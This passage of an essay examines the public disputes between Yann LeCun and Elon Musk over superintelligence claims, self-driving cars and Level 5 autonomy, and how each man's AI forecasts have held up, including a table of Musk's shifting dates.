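LeCun also had something to gain. Constantin (2026) points out in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that he was raising $1 billion for his own company, AMI Labs. It competes with xAI for investors and researchers. These interests are a reason to rely on the departures and the accounts rather than on LeCun's summary of them.

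Gizmodo said in its headline that the interview had reignited the feud, but its report quotes no response from Musk. The next direct exchange came five months later.

### Superintelligence without self-driving cars

On 22 November 2026, two days after the release of the Riemann proof, Musk wrote on X that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" and added, "Welcome to the Singularity." *Elon Musk* (Mark, 2026) links to the post, which was made at 11:26 UTC, a time calculated from its ID number in the same way as the dates of the December posts. Musk was replying to Liv Boeree, a podcaster and former professional poker player, according to a forum user in *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026).

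Andhrajyothy (2026), a Telugu-language news outlet, reports that LeCun answered sarcastically within about 19 hours, saying he had just learned that the world had superintelligence but still no Level 5 cars. He repeated his 2024 comparison with a 17-year-old, who learns to drive with 20 hours of practice. He also said that robots such as Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, could not come close to doing what an eight-year-old does without prior training, and that it would be better not to mention cats.

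Andhrajyothy reports that Musk was once confident that Teslas would reach Level 5 autonomy in 2021, and that the company's newest vehicle, the Cybercab, is still at Level 4. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a human could, while a Level 4 car can do so only in certain places or conditions, such as one city in good weather. Musk had recently said that Tesla's cars did not need Level 5.

He may be right commercially, since a taxi that never leaves its city can still make money. But that doesn't address LeCun's point. LeCun was comparing machines with people, and a person who learns to drive in one city can usually drive in another.

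Sources differ on whom LeCun was answering. Andhrajyothy presents his remarks as a reply to Musk. But Imperatrice (2026), in *La superintelligence est en train d’arriver*, contrasts them with a post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, who had called the Riemann proof a sign that superintelligence was coming. She quotes LeCun calling an AI that still can't drive "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* describes him as responding to both men. He may have posted more than once, and his objection applies equally to both.

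The strength of the objection depends on what "superintelligence" means. Zoom Tech defines it as a machine that surpasses the best humans in almost every field, including science, medicine and social skills. One mathematical proof that took months of guidance from a mathematician is not enough to show that. A failure to drive would be irrelevant if the word covered only intellectual work, but Musk did not restrict it that way. He also called the arrival "unequivocal", so LeCun could easily refute him with a single task that most adults can do.

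The singularity usually means a point at which AI systems design better AI systems and progress accelerates out of control. The proof was evidence of what AI could do in mathematics, but it wasn't evidence that this process had begun.

Musk may have had cars in mind as well. According to srmanuel, he also welcomed people to the singularity in connection with a new version of Full Self-Driving, which he said was 25 times safer. That would be a huge improvement, but a car that crashes 25 times less often than before could still fall short of Level 5 if it can't drive outside familiar areas.

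Marcus (2026) reports in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that less than three months earlier, on 31 August, Musk predicted that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He excluded tasks that require "shaping atoms". If he still held that view in November, he was announcing superintelligence before he expected AI to surpass people even at computer work.

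### How the December exchange differed

In the March 2024, May 2024 and November 2026 disputes, Musk made a claim and LeCun objected to it. In December 2025, LeCun made the claim, Hassabis objected, and Musk then joined in with "Demis is right". Musk did not insult LeCun or mention his papers, employer or age, so the comment was more polite than Musk's "you're going soft".

It also gave LeCun very little to answer. LeCun is not known to have replied to Musk on X that day. On 22 December he replied to Hassabis, who had made the arguments, and he and his co-authors did not respond to Musk by name until their paper two months later.

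The subject was different too, and LeCun's arguments against Musk are somewhat at odds with his argument against Hassabis. When he disputes Musk's forecasts, LeCun stresses how quickly people learn, but when he argues that human intelligence is not general, he stresses how little they can learn to do well. His example of quick learning is that any 17-year-old can master driving in 20 hours, although cars did not exist when the human brain evolved. Hassabis cited chess, science and the 747 as examples of the same sort of adaptability.

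LeCun can reconcile the driving example with his view that human intelligence is specialized. Driving depends on judging distances, predicting how objects will move and guessing what other people are about to do, and evolution did prepare people for all of these. In his view, a teenager learning to drive is applying specialized abilities for dealing with the physical world to a new task. A skill that people learn quickly but that has no such connection to survival would be harder for him to explain. Musk could have raised the driving example in December, since LeCun had used it against him, but he gave no examples.

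### Whose forecasts have been right?

LeCun has been right about every deadline that has passed. Teslas did not reach Level 5 in 2021, and AI smarter than any human did not arrive in 2025. In November 2026 he could still point out that no car had reached Level 5 and no system could learn to drive in 20 hours. Language models that controlled a simulated humanoid after a few practice runs may be the closest any machine has come to that kind of learning, and even the best often failed.

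LeCun's record is partly due to the kind of forecast he makes. Anyone who predicts that a great breakthrough will not happen next year will usually be right, whatever their reasons. LeCun's reasons have held up less well than his dates, because he expected LLMs to be much weaker at reasoning than they have turned out to be.

Musk's forecast that AI will be smarter than all humans combined is still open, but its date keeps moving.

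| When Musk made the forecast | Date he gave | Approximate time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 2029 | 5 years |
| January 2026 | 2030 | 4 years |
| July 2026 | About 2031 | 5 years |

The January figure comes from Andhrajyothy's account of what Musk said at Davos. More than two years after his first forecast, Musk thought the event was about as far away as before. If he had learned mainly that AI was progressing as fast as he expected, the time remaining should have shrunk. Still, a forecaster can have good reasons to change a date, and two years is not a large error for an event that nobody knows how to predict.

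Marcus sees the same pattern in Musk's shorter-term forecasts, where the date has moved from about the end of 2025 to the end of 2027. Marcus writes that "all he did was quietly push back the date". That is a little unfair, because the later forecast covers only digital tasks, not physical ones such as driving, cooking or tidying a room.

Musk's narrower forecast is also a better test of his disagreement with LeCun. LeCun expects LLMs to fall short in the physical world, most of which Musk's forecast now excludes. If AI can do every kind of computer work better than people by the end of 2027, Musk will have been right about something LeCun thought LLMs could not achieve, even if there are still no Level 5 cars.
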